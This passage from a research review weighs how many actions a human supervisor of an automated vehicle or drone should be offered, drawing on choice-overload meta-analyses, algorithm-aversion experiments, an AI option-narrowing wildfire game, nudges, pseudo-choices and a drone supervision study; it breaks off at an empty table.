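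In the thesis, Barlas suggested that the sense of agency may peak at some "optimum" number of options and fall beyond it, and named self-driving vehicles among the products whose designers would want to know that number. Control ratings showed no sign of a peak with up to four options. The experiments on keys and tones provide little evidence about longer lists, and most of the evidence on those comes from studies in shops.

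### Jams, chocolates and choice overload

Choice overload is the claim that too many options make people less satisfied or less willing to choose at all. In its best-known demonstration (Iyengar and Lepper, 2000, as described by Scheibehenne and colleagues), shoppers at an upscale grocery store saw a tasting table with either six or 24 exotic jams. The larger display attracted more people, but only 3% of those who saw it bought a jam, compared with 30% of those who saw the smaller one.

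In a second experiment, Iyengar and Lepper asked people to choose a chocolate from a selection of six or 30. Those with 30 options enjoyed making the choice more, but also found it more difficult and frustrating. They rated the chocolate they picked 5.5 out of 7, while people with six options rated theirs 6.3. Only 12% of the people with 30 options took a box of chocolates as payment instead of money, compared with 48% of those with six. Iyengar and Lepper also found that students wrote worse essays when they had more topics to choose from, a result closer to an employer's concerns.

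Scheibehenne repeated the jam experiment in a German supermarket with 504 people and found no negative effect of the larger display. Attempts to replicate the effect with exotic chocolates and with jelly beans also failed.

Scheibehenne and colleagues then combined 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants. Each experiment had randomly assigned people to a smaller or larger set of options, or shown them both. The main outcomes were satisfaction with the chosen option and whether people chose anything, and did not include autonomy. The results yielded 63 values of *d*, with positive values meaning that the larger set did worse. The average was 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12), so a larger set made practically no difference on average.

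Some experiments found strong overload, while others found strong benefits from more options. Chance would not explain about 68% of the variation between results. Removing the six highest and six lowest results left the average at practically zero but cut that figure to 22%, so a few extreme results account for much of the disagreement. Published papers were more likely than unpublished ones to report overload, and later experiments found less of it than earlier ones.

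People who knew the products or already had clear preferences reliably did better with more options. Researchers who believe in choice overload generally accept this, and argue that overload occurs only when the options are unfamiliar and none is obviously best. Trained supervisors should be familiar with their options. It is harder to say whether one option will be obviously best, because a vehicle that can identify the best manoeuvre has less need to request help.

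Some experiments in the meta-analysis are more relevant to supervisors than the average result is. Each pair of rows below compares two conditions within one experiment.

| What people chose, and from how many | Condition | *d* (positive means the longer list did worse) |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolates, 6 or 30 | No time pressure | 0.08 |
| Chocolates, 6 or 30 | Time pressure | 1.21 |
| Pencils, 6 or 30 | One attribute each | −0.12 |
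| Pencils, 6 or 30 | Six attributes each | 0.81 |
| MP3 players, 6 or 30 | Four attributes each | −0.28 |
| MP3 players, 6 or 30 | Nine attributes each | 0.54 |
| Chocolates, 4 or 16 | Clear idea of the ideal chocolate | −0.36 |
| Chocolates, 4 or 16 | No clear idea | 0.72 |

The first pair, from an unpublished 2008 study by Inbar and colleagues, is the most relevant to emergencies. Under time pressure, people who chose from 30 chocolates were much less satisfied than those who chose from six, but without it there was hardly any difference. However, each condition had only 21 people, and going by the variances that Scheibehenne and colleagues list, the difference between the two conditions falls just short of the usual significance threshold (*z* is about 1.7). The result is worth testing in a larger experiment before anyone uses it to redesign a control room.

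In experiments with pencils and MP3 players, Greifeneder, Scheibehenne and Kleber (2010) found that a longer list did harm only when each item came with more details to compare. An automated vehicle that shows each proposed route as a line on a map may be able to offer more routes than one that also lists each route's length, delay, estimated risk and any traffic rule it would break. Designers who worry about overload could try removing details before they remove options.

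A later meta-analysis by Chernev and colleagues (2015) also examined when overload appears. According to Yeung and colleagues' summary, set size made no substantial difference to satisfaction or to whether people chose, but overload could appear when the decision or the set itself was complex. People unfamiliar with the subject also tended to do better with fewer options. More recently, Hu, Meng and He reported in *Choice overload interferes early processing and necessitates late compensation* that more options led people to judge the choice negatively and want to avoid it, even when they had plenty of time.

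### Too few options

A list can also be too short. In the mental health experiment by Yeung and colleagues, offering a single exercise put many people off, but there was no sign that offering sixteen overloaded anyone. Of those offered sixteen, 56% decided to practise one, compared with 51% of those offered four, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

People offered more exercises were more satisfied with the decision, but this result is weaker than it looks because one of the scale's two questions was directly about the number of options. The groups did not differ reliably in satisfaction with the exercise itself or in engagement with it.

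Yeung and colleagues also expected people who find it hard to choose between many alternatives to benefit from a shorter list. They found no evidence of this, or that people who like many options benefited more from having sixteen. If the same is true of supervisors, asking them how many options they want would be a poor way to decide how many to offer. One possible reason the researchers give for the absence of overload is that participants lost nothing by choosing an exercise, so they had little to regret. This may not apply to supervisors, whose mistakes can be expensive.

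### From 24 jams to six emergency actions

The shopping experiments provide little evidence about lists of two to six actions. In every comparison that Scheibehenne and colleagues included, the larger set had at least ten options, and it averaged 34. The smaller sets averaged seven options and most often had five or six. The short list of six jams that supposedly helped people buy was as long as the longest list in Faas and colleagues' drone experiment. Even a strong and reliable overload effect at 24 options would not show whether two options are better than six.

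The consequences of not choosing also differ. A shopper can walk past the jam, as most did in both groups, and in the experiment this counted as a failure of motivation. A supervisor who does nothing leaves a vehicle stranded or lets a drone crash. Hesitation could therefore be more harmful in a control room than in a shop, even if it takes more options to cause it. But someone paid to answer every request cannot easily lose interest in choosing, so any effect of having too many options would have to appear in slower decisions, more errors or lower satisfaction.

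The difficulty of a choice depends on more than the number of options, and this finding does carry over to supervisors. Six familiar buttons with one-word labels are probably easier to choose from than three unfamiliar routes described in detail. The argument about errors doesn't depend on overload, because a bad option is dangerous even on a list of two.

### Letting an algorithm remove the bad options

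A system that removes bad options has to estimate which ones are bad. One way to do this is with a prediction set, which is a list of plausible answers. For example, a program that identifies objects in photographs can return "wolf or husky" when it is uncertain. Conformal prediction builds these sets so that they contain the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The program's developers first test it on examples with known answers and find the score that the right answer reaches in 95% of them. For a new photograph, the program then lists every answer that reaches that score. The list tends to be longer when the photograph is more ambiguous.

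Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested conformal sets in a preregistered randomised trial. People who received them were more accurate than people who received sets of a fixed size, even though both kinds had the same guaranteed chance of containing the right answer. This supports offering short lists when the machine is confident and longer ones when it is not, rather than the same number of options in every situation. A longer conformal set also signals to the person that the machine is less sure.

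*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that a prediction set does not show a supervisor which of its options are more credible. A person who receives probabilities can combine them with what they already know, but it is less clear how a rational person should use an unranked set. They could choose only from the set, or they could treat it as a hint and look outside it, so offering the set as advice does not guarantee that they will avoid the options it excludes.

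### Narrowing choices in a wildfire game

The alternative is to make the excluded options unselectable. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) did this in a game where each decision affects the next. The forest is a grid of 100 tiles, some on fire. On each turn, the player puts out one burning tile, and the fire may then spread from the others to healthy tiles beside them. The number of trees on a tile, from one to nine, shows how easily it catches fire. Unattended fires burn out after three turns. The game ends when nothing is burning, and the score is the number of healthy tiles left.

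The researchers first trained an AI agent on 150,000 simulated games. In any position, the agent scores each burning tile by how good it would be to put it out. The system then rescales the scores from 0 for the worst tile to 1 for the best, and keeps every tile whose score is within a margin, ε, of the best. With a margin of 1, the player can select any burning tile. With a margin of 0, usually only the highest-scoring tile is left. Tiles outside the margin stay on the screen but are faded, and the player cannot select them.

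If five tiles have scores of 1, 0.96, 0.91, 0.60 and 0, a margin of 0.1 leaves the player with three of them. If the scores are 1, 0.70, 0.45, 0.20 and 0, the same margin leaves only one. The list is therefore longer when the agent scores more tiles close to the best. The actual system also gives every tile except the best a small random boost, typically around 0.01, before applying the margin, so the chance of getting a particular list changes smoothly with the margin.

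If similar margins produce similar average results, researchers can find the best margin without testing every value. The researchers' search method divides the range from 0 to 1 in half and has people play games at the midpoint of each half. It discards any interval whose results are clearly worse than the best, splits the remaining ones in half and repeats with more games at each midpoint. When the researchers ran this method on their experimental data, it settled on the best margin. A designer could use the same approach to tune the length of a supervisor's list, given enough decisions with a measurable result.

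The experiment had 1,600 participants, who played ten games each with varying margins. People did best with margins of around 0.1. With the best margin, they did about 30% better than people who could select any burning tile, and 2.3% better than the agent playing alone. The measure was essentially the number of tiles that caught fire, so the 30% improvement means roughly 30% less forest lost.

Most of that gain came from the agent. People with the narrowed list lost 30% less forest than people on their own and 2.3% less than the agent, so the agent by itself must have lost about 28% less than people on their own. Leaving the player some choice added only about two percentage points, but the difference was statistically significant. The result supports removing most of the weak options but counts against leaving only one option.

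A well-tuned system of this kind should never do worse on average than the person or the agent alone. A margin of 1 gives the person full control and a margin of 0 gives the agent practically full control, so the best margin must do at least as well as either. This holds only for the task used in the tuning, and Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was a toy game. They also used the same margin in every position, although one that varied with the situation might do better. If the agent wrongly fades the best tile, the player cannot get it back.

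The improvement is hard to translate into a recommended number of options because the researchers tuned a margin, and the number of tiles within it changed from turn to turn. A margin of 0.1 could leave one tile or ten, depending on the position.

It is even harder to say how the narrowing affected the players' autonomy or motivation, because nobody asked them about either. At each turn, Straitouri and colleagues recorded the state of the forest, the tile the player selected and the resulting loss. Cresswell and colleagues' result also concerns accuracy rather than autonomy or motivation. The wildfire game would have been a good place to ask, since reactance theory predicts that players should resent the faded tiles. But the players had some reason to tolerate the restriction, because the researchers doubled the pay of the top-scoring 10%, and a system that improved a player's score might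 have earned them more money.

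## The case that the kind of choice matters more than the number

Unlike the arguments for longer or shorter lists, which focus on the number of options, a third view holds that people need some real say in what happens, and that the number of options is a poor measure of whether they have it. Two buttons, one that makes a vehicle wait and one that sends it round an obstacle, give its supervisor a real decision, which six buttons that all make it wait do not. On this view, designers should consider what the options do and which parts of the task the supervisor decides before considering how many options to show.

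*Choice freedom*, a review of consumer research by Botti, Iyengar and McGill (2022), distinguishes autonomy from personal control. People can feel autonomy even when they don't know the outcome, whereas personal control is the feeling that a decision will bring about the outcome they want. A contestant on the game show *Let's Make a Deal* can open any of three doors, which gives them autonomy, but they have little control because the doors hide the prizes. If they could see what was behind the doors, the same three options would also give them control. A supervisor who doesn't know what the vehicle will do after each button is pressed is in much the same position as the contestant, and adding another button would not give them more control.

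### A little control over an imperfect algorithm

The best-known evidence for this view comes from research on forecasting. People often refuse to use an algorithm once they know it makes mistakes, even when it is more accurate than they are. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would use such an algorithm if they could change its forecasts.

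In their first experiment, 288 people predicted how 20 real high-school students ranked on a mathematics test, using nine facts about each student. They could use the forecasts of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and they earned a bonus for accurate forecasts. When people had to choose between the model's unaltered forecasts and their own, only 32% chose the model. The share was 76% among people who could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among people who could overrule 10 of the 20.

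The second experiment, with 816 people online, varied the size of the permitted adjustment.

| Permitted adjustment | People who chose the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | None |
| Up to 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.33 percentiles |
| Up to 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.61 percentiles |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.00 percentiles |

In whole percentiles, these limits allow one, five, 11 and 21 possible forecasts. Going from one forecast to five raised acceptance by 21 percentage points, while going from five to 21 raised it by only three more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the forecast but did not much care about having more. The drone experiment by Faas and colleagues fits this pattern, since perceived autonomy jumped when the number of options went from one to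 two.

It is less certain that the size of the allowed adjustment doesn't matter than that allowing some adjustment helps. Each group had about 208 people, so the margin of error on that three-point difference is about nine points either way. The researchers also note that they tested no adjustment limit smaller than 2 percentiles or larger than 10. The preference doesn't seem to be specific to machines either. In a further study, permission to adjust raised the share of people willing to use another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, and an algorithm's from 46% to 69%.

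A third experiment measured satisfaction, which is closer to autonomy and motivation than agreeing to use an algorithm is. The researchers gave 818 people one of three methods for making ten forecasts, then asked how satisfied they were with it. Based on the reported test statistics, people who could adjust the model's forecasts were between 0.5 and 0.6 standard deviations more satisfied than people who had to accept them. Satisfaction differed by only about 0.06 standard deviations between people whose adjustments were limited to 10 percentiles and people who had no limit.

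Everyone then chose a method for ten more forecasts. Among people who had been able to make adjustments, 30% now left the forecasts entirely to the model, compared with 12% of those who had not. Having control may have made people more willing to give it up. Another possible reason is that the group without adjustments had made no forecasts of their own, so they had not learned how inaccurate their forecasts would be.

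The limit also protected accuracy. In the second round, people who used the 10-percentile limit were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, compared with 20.3 for people who adjusted freely. This is encouraging for a designer who wants to restrict supervisors without annoying them. But Dietvorst and colleagues point out that a tight limit could reduce accuracy when the person knows something important that the algorithm doesn't, and a vehicle that requests help presumably lacks something the supervisor can provide. Forecasts are also easy to adjust slightly, whereas a supervisor choosing between braking and swerving has no slight adjustment to make.

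### How much the options differ

An extra option gives a supervisor little more control if it leads to the same outcome as an existing one. In *Instrumental Divergence and the Value of Control*, Mistry and Liljeholm (2016) proposed measuring this by instrumental divergence, the degree to which the available actions differ in their likely outcomes.

The measure uses entropy, which is the uncertainty about an outcome, in bits. If the possible outcomes of an action have probabilities *p*, its entropy *H* is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. An action with a certain outcome has an entropy of 0, and an action with two equally likely outcomes has an entropy of 1 bit. To find the divergence *D* of *n* actions with outcome distributions *P*₁ to *P*ₙ, one takes the entropy of the averaged distribution and subtracts the average entropy of the separate actions:

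*D* = *H*((*P*₁ + … + *P*ₙ) / *n*) − (*H*(*P*₁) + … + *H*(*P*ₙ)) / *n*

The first term is how uncertain the outcome would be if someone pressed a button at random. The second is the uncertainty that remains once we know which button they pressed. The difference is how much knowing the button reduces our uncertainty about the outcome.

Suppose a supervisor has six buttons that all make the vehicle wait. The averaged distribution gives "wait" a probability of 1, so its entropy is 0. Each button's own entropy is also 0, so the divergence is 0 bits. Now suppose there are two buttons, one that always makes the vehicle wait and one that always makes it drive round the obstacle. The averaged distribution is half "wait" and half "drive round", so its entropy is 1 bit. Each button's own entropy is again 0, so we subtract nothing and the divergence is 1 bit. The table shows some less tidy cases.

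| Buttons | What they do | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Six | All make the vehicle wait | 0 bits |
| Two | One waits and one drives round | 1 bit |
| Two | The same, but each does the other's job 10% of the time | 0.53 bits |
| Six | Five wait and one drives round | 0.65 bits |
| Six | Each has its own certain outcome | 2.58 bits |

The number of options still matters on this measure because it limits the maximum score, which is 1 bit for two actions and 2.58 bits for six. Increasing the list from two manoeuvres to six therefore allows more control, but only if the new manoeuvres do something different. Reliability also affects the score. Two buttons that sometimes do the wrong thing score about half as much as two that always work, which fits Barlas and Kopp's finding that people felt more in control when the arrow matched the key they pressed.

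The measure has some odd results. It gives every button equal weight, so a supervisor with five buttons for waiting and one for driving scores lower than a supervisor with one of each, even though both can bring about the same outcomes. It also ignores how much the outcomes matter. A choice between two routes that differ by one street scores 1 bit, and so does a choice between a safe manoeuvre and a disastrous one, although the right choice in the second case is obvious. The score also depends on whether leaving the vehicle standing counts as an action. If it does, even a supervisor with a single proposal scores 1 bit.

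Mistry and Liljeholm tested whether people prefer high divergence by having 24 students gamble in an imaginary casino. Four slot machines paid out coloured tokens. Two gave a green token 70% of the time and a red one 30% of the time, while the other two gave blue instead of green. Before each round of six plays, the student chose one of two rooms, each with two machines. In some rooms the machines had identical odds (a divergence of 0 bits), and in others they had different odds (0.7 bits). When the average payouts were equal, the students chose the rooms with different machines much more often than chance (*d* = 1.02).

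This could mean that people value control for its own sake, but the students also had a practical reason for their preference. The tokens sometimes changed in value, always after the student had committed to a room. Someone in a room with two different machines could then switch to the one that paid better. Mistry and Liljeholm acknowledge that the preference might have been weaker if the values had stayed the same.

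They also suggest that students sacrificed earnings for control, because students did not reliably avoid the room with different machines when its expected payout was lower. But that payout, $1.95 per play compared with $2.30 in the other room, was an average over the two machines, and the better machine paid $2.30 on its own. A student who used only that machine would have sacrificed nothing, and the money was imaginary in any case.

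A supervisor has a similar practical reason to want options that differ, because traffic changes and a manoeuvre that was right a minute ago may now be wrong. The casino result therefore supports offering varied options whether or not control has any value of its own. It does not show that variety matters more than number, because every room had two machines.

In a second experiment with another 24 students, a computer played in one of the two rooms offered, alternating between the machines. The students no longer preferred rooms with different machines when the computer would be playing in them. They also preferred playing for themselves more strongly when the machines differed than when they were the same. Both effects were moderate and only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.025 and 0.039), but they suggest that people want to choose mainly when their choice changes something.

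People must also be able to see how the options differ. Botti and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment in which some participants chose an option and others received the same one. Choosing made people more satisfied if they had information that let them tell which options were better, but it made no difference if the options all looked alike. Three routes that differ greatly on the road may therefore feel like one if they look nearly identical on a map.

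### Having a reason to choose

Even when two options differ, a person may have no reason to prefer one. *Rational choices elicit stronger sense of agency in brain and behavior* (Yavuz, Bonicalzi and colleagues, 2025) separated choosing for a reason from picking at random. On each of 240 trials, 53 participants selected one of two coloured balls. Each colour was worth between one and four points, which participants learned by trial and error, and any ball had a 50% chance of earning no points. On some trials the balls had different colours, so participants could choose the more valuable one, and on others the balls were identical. After seeing the result, participants rated how much control they had felt over it.

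People rated their sense of control 0.09 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when they could choose between different balls rather than identical ones. There were always two options, so the number of options cannot explain the difference. Larger prizes might explain some of it, because they also made people feel more in control. Someone who always took the more valuable ball would win an average of 3.3 points in a successful trial with different balls, but 2.5 with identical ones.

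Yavuz and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared wins after choosing the better ball with wins after choosing the worse one. Control ratings were higher after the better choice, again by 0.09, but the gap shrank to 0.03 among wins of three points and disappeared among wins of two points. Having a good reason probably adds something to the feeling of control, but less than the overall differences suggest.

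The same experiment bears on whether supervisors mind that a system has filtered their options. On some trials, the screen showed a black box that might contain one or two extra balls, which participants could not select. They gave their ratings before seeing what was in the box. The possibility of missing something lowered their ratings by only 0.01. A supervisor who knows that the vehicle has discarded some manoeuvres may hardly mind, although one who later learns that a discarded manoeuvre was the right one would have a better reason to object.

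Another experiment that Botti and colleagues describe suggests that the ideal choice is not one with an obviously right answer. When the experimenters presented the choice as a matter of pleasure, people were more satisfied with an option they had chosen than with the same option imposed by someone else. Choosing brought no extra satisfaction when the experimenters presented it as a practical matter. The review's explanation is that a practical choice feels less free because it is about getting the answer right by an outside standard.

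Nearly everything a supervisor decides is practical in this sense. Having a reason to prefer one manoeuvre may help the decision feel like their own, but an overwhelming reason may make the choice feel more like following an instruction. Supervisors may benefit most from choosing between two acceptable manoeuvres that differ in ways that call for judgement, such as when one route is slower but disrupts other traffic less.

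### Who decides what, when and how

A supervisor can also have a say in parts of the job that the list of options doesn't cover. *A functional analysis of personal autonomy* (Zhang, Sankaran and Aarts, 2023) divides autonomy into three decisions: what to do, when to do it and how to do it. In the paper's experiments, another person or an AI system could take over any of these decisions. Losing any one of them lowered people's sense of agency, and in an experiment about organisations it also lowered their motivation to pursue the goal. Whether a person or an AI system imposed the restriction made a negligible difference. If that holds in control rooms, a machine's restrictions should affect supervisors about as much as a manager's.

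In *The impact of restricting 'what', 'when' and 'how' decisions on experienced agency*, Vernhout, Marien and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with restrictions imposed by institutions such as employers and governments. For the first experiment, they asked 150 people recruited online to imagine five situations, including planning a holiday and drawing up a work plan. For each situation, participants considered all eight combinations of who decided what to do, when to do it and how. They rated their freedom of choice, their control, how restricted they felt and how responsible they would feel for failure, and the researchers combined these ratings into one score on a seven-point scale.

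The second experiment used three of the situations with 95 students. Some of them also read a message saying they would be fully free to enjoy the result once they reached the goal. The table shows how far the score fell when the institution took over each decision. The figures for the second experiment cover only the students who did not read the message.

| Decision taken over by the institution | Drop in the first experiment | Drop in the second experiment |
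|---|---|---|
| What to do | 1.93 points | 1.95 points |
| How to do it | 1.61 points | 1.56 points |
| When to do it | 1.37 points | 1.20 points |

Losing all three decisions lowered people's scores by about five points on a scale with a six-point range. The message about future freedom did not reduce these drops. Among students who read it, losing the decision about what to do had a slightly larger effect (2.12 points). Reminding supervisors how pleased the passengers will be is therefore unlikely to compensate for a lack of say.

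These effects are very large by the standards of psychology, probably in large part because of the method. On each trial, participants saw a diagram of who controlled each decision, so part of the drop may reflect what they saw, as with Faas and colleagues' autonomy scale. The institution also took over each decision completely, so the experiments did not test what happens when someone keeps the decision but has fewer options for it.

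The three-way division between what, when and how is still useful for thinking about supervision. A remote supervisor usually does not choose the goal, which is to get the vehicle moving safely, or when to act, because the vehicle requests help when it gets stuck. A list of manoeuvres lets the supervisor choose only how to act, and a longer list gives them no more control over the goal or the timing.

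Vernhout and colleagues suggest that freedom in one decision can partly make up for restrictions on another. For example, a city that bans private cars from its centre could emphasise that people may visit at any time of day and do whatever they like there. Similarly, a control room could keep the list of manoeuvres short but let supervisors decide which of several waiting vehicles to help first, giving them some say over when to act. This would suit routine requests better than emergencies, in which supervisors have little real choice about the order.

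### Steering without removing anything

A nudge makes one option more likely to be chosen by changing how the choice is presented, while leaving every option selectable. For example, a system might preselect one manoeuvre or mention that most supervisors choose it.

Some philosophers argue that nudges harm autonomy because people are often unaware of the influence and cannot resist it. Telling people about the nudge might address that objection, but Wilkinson also argues that a nudge perverts a decision by making it depend on something the person would not consider relevant, such as which box was already ticked. In *The effect of nudges on autonomy in hypothetical and real life settings*, Wachner, Adriaanse and De Ridder (2021) tested whether people feel this harm to their autonomy.

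All three studies used the same small request. Participants could fill out the normal version of an online questionnaire or help the researchers by filling out one that took five minutes longer, for no extra pay. In the default condition, the longer version was already selected. In another, participants saw a note that most people chose the longer version.

In the first study, 451 people imagined the request and predicted how they would feel. Expected autonomy was 3.96 out of 5 without a nudge and 3.80 with either nudge, a difference just short of statistical significance. People also expected to be less satisfied with their decision if the longer version was already selected (*d* = 0.42). In the second study, 454 people actually made the choice. The default changed what people chose, but those who were given it reported no less autonomy than the others.

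The third study compared imagined and real choices among 1,322 participants. People who imagined the default expected it to harm their autonomy, but only if the researchers explained how it worked. People who actually faced the default reported no loss of autonomy, with or without the explanation.

This casts some doubt on the large numbers from the what, when and how experiments, which also asked people to imagine being restricted. Wachner and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to overestimate how strongly events will affect their feelings. A supervisor who reads about a plan to shorten the list may dislike it more than one who works with the shorter list. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a default leaves every option open, unlike an institution that decides what people do. In addition, only five minutes of someone's time was at stake in the questionnaire.

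If the objection to nudges is that people do not notice their influence, a questionnaire in which people report no loss of autonomy cannot answer it. Unnoticed influence can even make people feel more in control. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a review of research on how people interact with automated systems, describes experiments in which a cue appeared too briefly for participants to see it consciously. Participants reported a greater sense of control when the cue matched the key they then pressed. In a later experiment, a matching cue had this effect only if the key press led to something unexpected.

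Whether steering supports or undermines a supervisor may therefore depend more on its purpose than on how it feels. Catena, Tummolini and Santucci (2025), in *Human autonomy with AI in the loop*, treat autonomy as self-control and argue that recommender systems can strengthen or weaken it. These systems can help people make decisions by filtering information, but they can also be used to control people remotely by reducing their freedom of action. A recommended manoeuvre helps the supervisor if it saves them from reading five poor ones. It might be a form of control if the company placed it at the top because it is cheaper, and the screen could look the same in both cases.

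Explaining a recommendation in detail may slightly reduce the recipient's sense of autonomy, even though it seems like an obvious way to respect them. In *The Transparency Paradox*, 557 business students made organisational decisions with the help of AI recommendations. Those given detailed reasons reported slightly less autonomy than those given minimal explanation (3.73 against 3.84, *d* = −0.19). With an effect of that size, the average student given minimal explanation felt more autonomous than about 58% of those given detailed reasons.

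One possible explanation is that a complete argument for one option leaves the person with nothing to contribute except agreement. But students who scored high on openness to experience benefited from the detailed reasons, and the effect disappeared by ages 23 to 25. Most paid supervisors are probably older than that. A difference this small is a poor reason to withhold an explanation that could help a supervisor judge whether the recommendation is sound.

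### Choices that change nothing

If a little choice is enough to satisfy people, an employer might be tempted to offer a pseudo-choice, whose options make no real difference to the outcome. For example, a screen might offer "proceed with care" and "proceed when clear" even though the vehicle does the same thing after either.

Some evidence suggests that options can increase motivation or the feeling of control even when they give people no real control over the task. Patall and colleagues found the largest gains in motivation from choices that had no bearing on the task, and Barlas and Kopp's participants felt more control with four keys than with one, although the extra keys gave them none. Researchers also create illusions of control deliberately, so that they can study the feeling of control separately from actual control. *The Interplay Between Affective Processing and Sense of Agency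 During Action Regulation* (Kaiser, Buciuman and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments in which participants believe that outcomes depend on their actions when the experimenter has fixed them in advance.

Other findings suggest that pseudo-choices would often fail. Participants in the ball game felt less control when they had to pick between identical options, and the casino students were less keen to play for themselves when both machines had the same odds. In the 2006 experiment, choosing among options that looked alike did not increase satisfaction. The most likely way to reconcile these results is that people respond to differences they believe exist. If so, a pseudo-choice depends on keeping the supervisor misinformed. Someone who answers dozens of requests in a shift has many chances to notice that two buttons always do the same thing, and after that the second button only adds to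 what they have to read.

A choice can be trivial without being deceptive. Someone who names the character in a mathematics game knows that the name won't affect the sums, and the character does get that name. Similarly, letting supervisors arrange their own screens might make the job more pleasant, and nobody would mistake it for control over the vehicle.

The ethical objection to a pseudo-choice is that it gives people the feeling of having a say instead of real influence. That feeling can be useful to an employer because it keeps people from asking for more. Dietvorst and colleagues warn managers that employees who must use an algorithm's forecasts unchanged may become dissatisfied or push for a change. For employees, pushing for a change may be the right response to having no influence over their work. A pseudo-choice would make them less inclined to complain without giving them any more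 influence.

False control could also be dangerous. Kaiser and colleagues note that researchers have linked an inflated sense of agency to irrational behaviour, such as gambling addicts' belief that they can control chance outcomes. A supervisor who believes that "proceed with care" makes the vehicle more careful might press it when they should have deactivated the vehicle. Botti and colleagues argue that when onlookers overestimate how much freedom someone had, they may attribute the outcome too much to that person and too little to the situation, which matters for judging moral responsibility after an accident.

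Defenders of limited choice can reply that a small amount of control can still be real, and that people need not be deceived to benefit from it. In the forecasting experiments, participants knew how far they could adjust the model because the researchers made them type out a sentence stating the rule. Their adjustments changed the forecasts that determined their pay. They also made smaller errors and earned larger bonuses than people who could not adjust the model, mainly because more of them agreed to use it.

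This reply works for limits that people know about, and it suggests a way to distinguish an honest restriction from a pseudo-choice. The designer can tell supervisors exactly what each option does and then ask again whether the decisions feel like their own, a feeling that should fade if it depended on a false belief.

An openly stated limit is not necessarily fair. A correction of 2 percentiles does little for a model that is off by 17.5 on average, and participants may have accepted it because it was better than nothing. They were also free to reject the model and use their own forecasts, as about three in ten did. A paid supervisor who finds the list of options too restrictive usually has no alternative except to find another job.

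## The direct test: one, two, four or six actions for a drone supervisor

Most studies that vary the number of options involve shoppers or people pressing keys. Faas and colleagues varied it for 274 people supervising an automated drone. They released the experiment as a preprint in October 2024, and a new version of the paper, *AI Support in Safety-Critical Tasks* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), reported the same experiment at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in June 2026. The 2026 version stresses that "only extreme restriction" improved performance.

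The three views predict different results. If every added option helps, perceived autonomy and motivation should rise at each step from one action to two, four and six. If fewer options are better, workload, errors and decision times should fall each time the list gets shorter. If the kind of choice matters more than the number, the large change should come between one action and two, when the supervisor goes from approving an action to choosing one. Mistry and Liljeholm's instrumental divergence would even be highest with two actions if only one action saves the drone, because each further action would also crash it.

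All three views could be partly right, because they concern different outcomes. Faas and colleagues expected a restriction to reduce autonomy, but also to reduce workload and errors. They could not tell which effect would be stronger, so they asked open research questions instead of predicting a direction.

### Ten flights with seven seconds to decide

The researchers recruited 280 people through Prolific, a website for online studies, and paid them £6.32 for a session that typically took 40 minutes. They left out four people who did not want their data used and two who had technical problems. Each of the four groups had 68 or 69 people, and the number of actions a participant could select stayed the same throughout.

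Participants watched ten 40-second videos of simulated flights by a delivery drone. The screen showed the camera picture beside readings such as altitude, battery level, wind speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle. Thirty seconds into each flight, a sound announced a critical situation, such as a broken camera or trees in the drone's path, and the display highlighted the readings that showed the cause. Ten seconds later the video disappeared and six actions took its place: fly higher, fly lower, fly left, fly right, land immediately, or land at a named location. Participants had seven seconds to select one or reject them all.

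All six actions were always on the screen. In three of the groups, a simulated AI system greyed out two, four or five of them as not recommended, and participants could not select the greyed-out actions. In each of the first nine flights, exactly one action saved the drone, and the system never greyed it out. In these flights, participants with one selectable action could therefore select only the correct one. For the groups with two and four selectable actions, the researchers left selectable the wrong actions that people had chosen most often in an earlier study of the same flights.

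After each decision, participants answered three open questions explaining it and then learned whether the drone had survived. In the tenth flight, every action led to a crash, because the researchers wanted everyone to experience at least one and answer questions about responsibility for it. Participants rated autonomy, meaningfulness, motivation, satisfaction and workload on seven-point scales after the first, fifth, ninth and tenth flights.

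### The change from one action to two

The table gives each group's average over the four ratings, calculated from the estimates in Faas and colleagues' statistical model. The last column lists the differences that were significant in their separate tests of the groups.

| Rating (1 to 7) | One action | Two | Four | Six | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived autonomy | 4.11 | 4.72 | 4.73 | 4.91 | One lower than two, four and six |
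| Meaningfulness | 4.77 | 5.19 | 5.15 | 5.36 | One lower than two and six |
| Task motivation | 4.97 | 5.28 | 5.20 | 5.20 | None |
| Workload | 3.15 | 3.32 | 3.50 | 3.53 | One lower than four and six |

The autonomy ratings most closely match the third view's prediction. A second action raised perceived autonomy by 0.61 points, about half a standard deviation, while the next four together added only 0.19. People with six actions gave the highest ratings of both autonomy and meaningfulness, as someone who favours longer lists would expect, but their ratings were not reliably higher than those of people with two.

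Meaningfulness followed much the same pattern. People with one action differed reliably from those with two and six but not from those with four. The averages for two and four are almost identical, however, so these results are not evidence that four actions made the work less meaningful than two.

The workload ratings only slightly support the view that fewer options are better. Participants with one action had the easiest task, since their only button was always correct, but they rated their workload only about 0.4 points lower than participants who had to find the right action among six. Perhaps most of the work was watching the video and tracking the readings, which all four groups had to do.

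Motivation did not differ reliably between the groups, although the three groups with a choice all rated it 0.2 to 0.3 points higher than the group without one. Based on the model's standard errors, the difference between one action and two could plausibly be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.8 points. So restricting people to one action may have left their motivation unchanged, or lowered it by as much as it lowered their autonomy.

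### Did the effects grow over time?

Both versions of the study report that the effects on autonomy and meaningfulness grew stronger over time. The next table shows how much higher each group's rating was than that of people with one action.

| Advantage over one action | After flight 1 | After flight 5 | After flight 9 | After flight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
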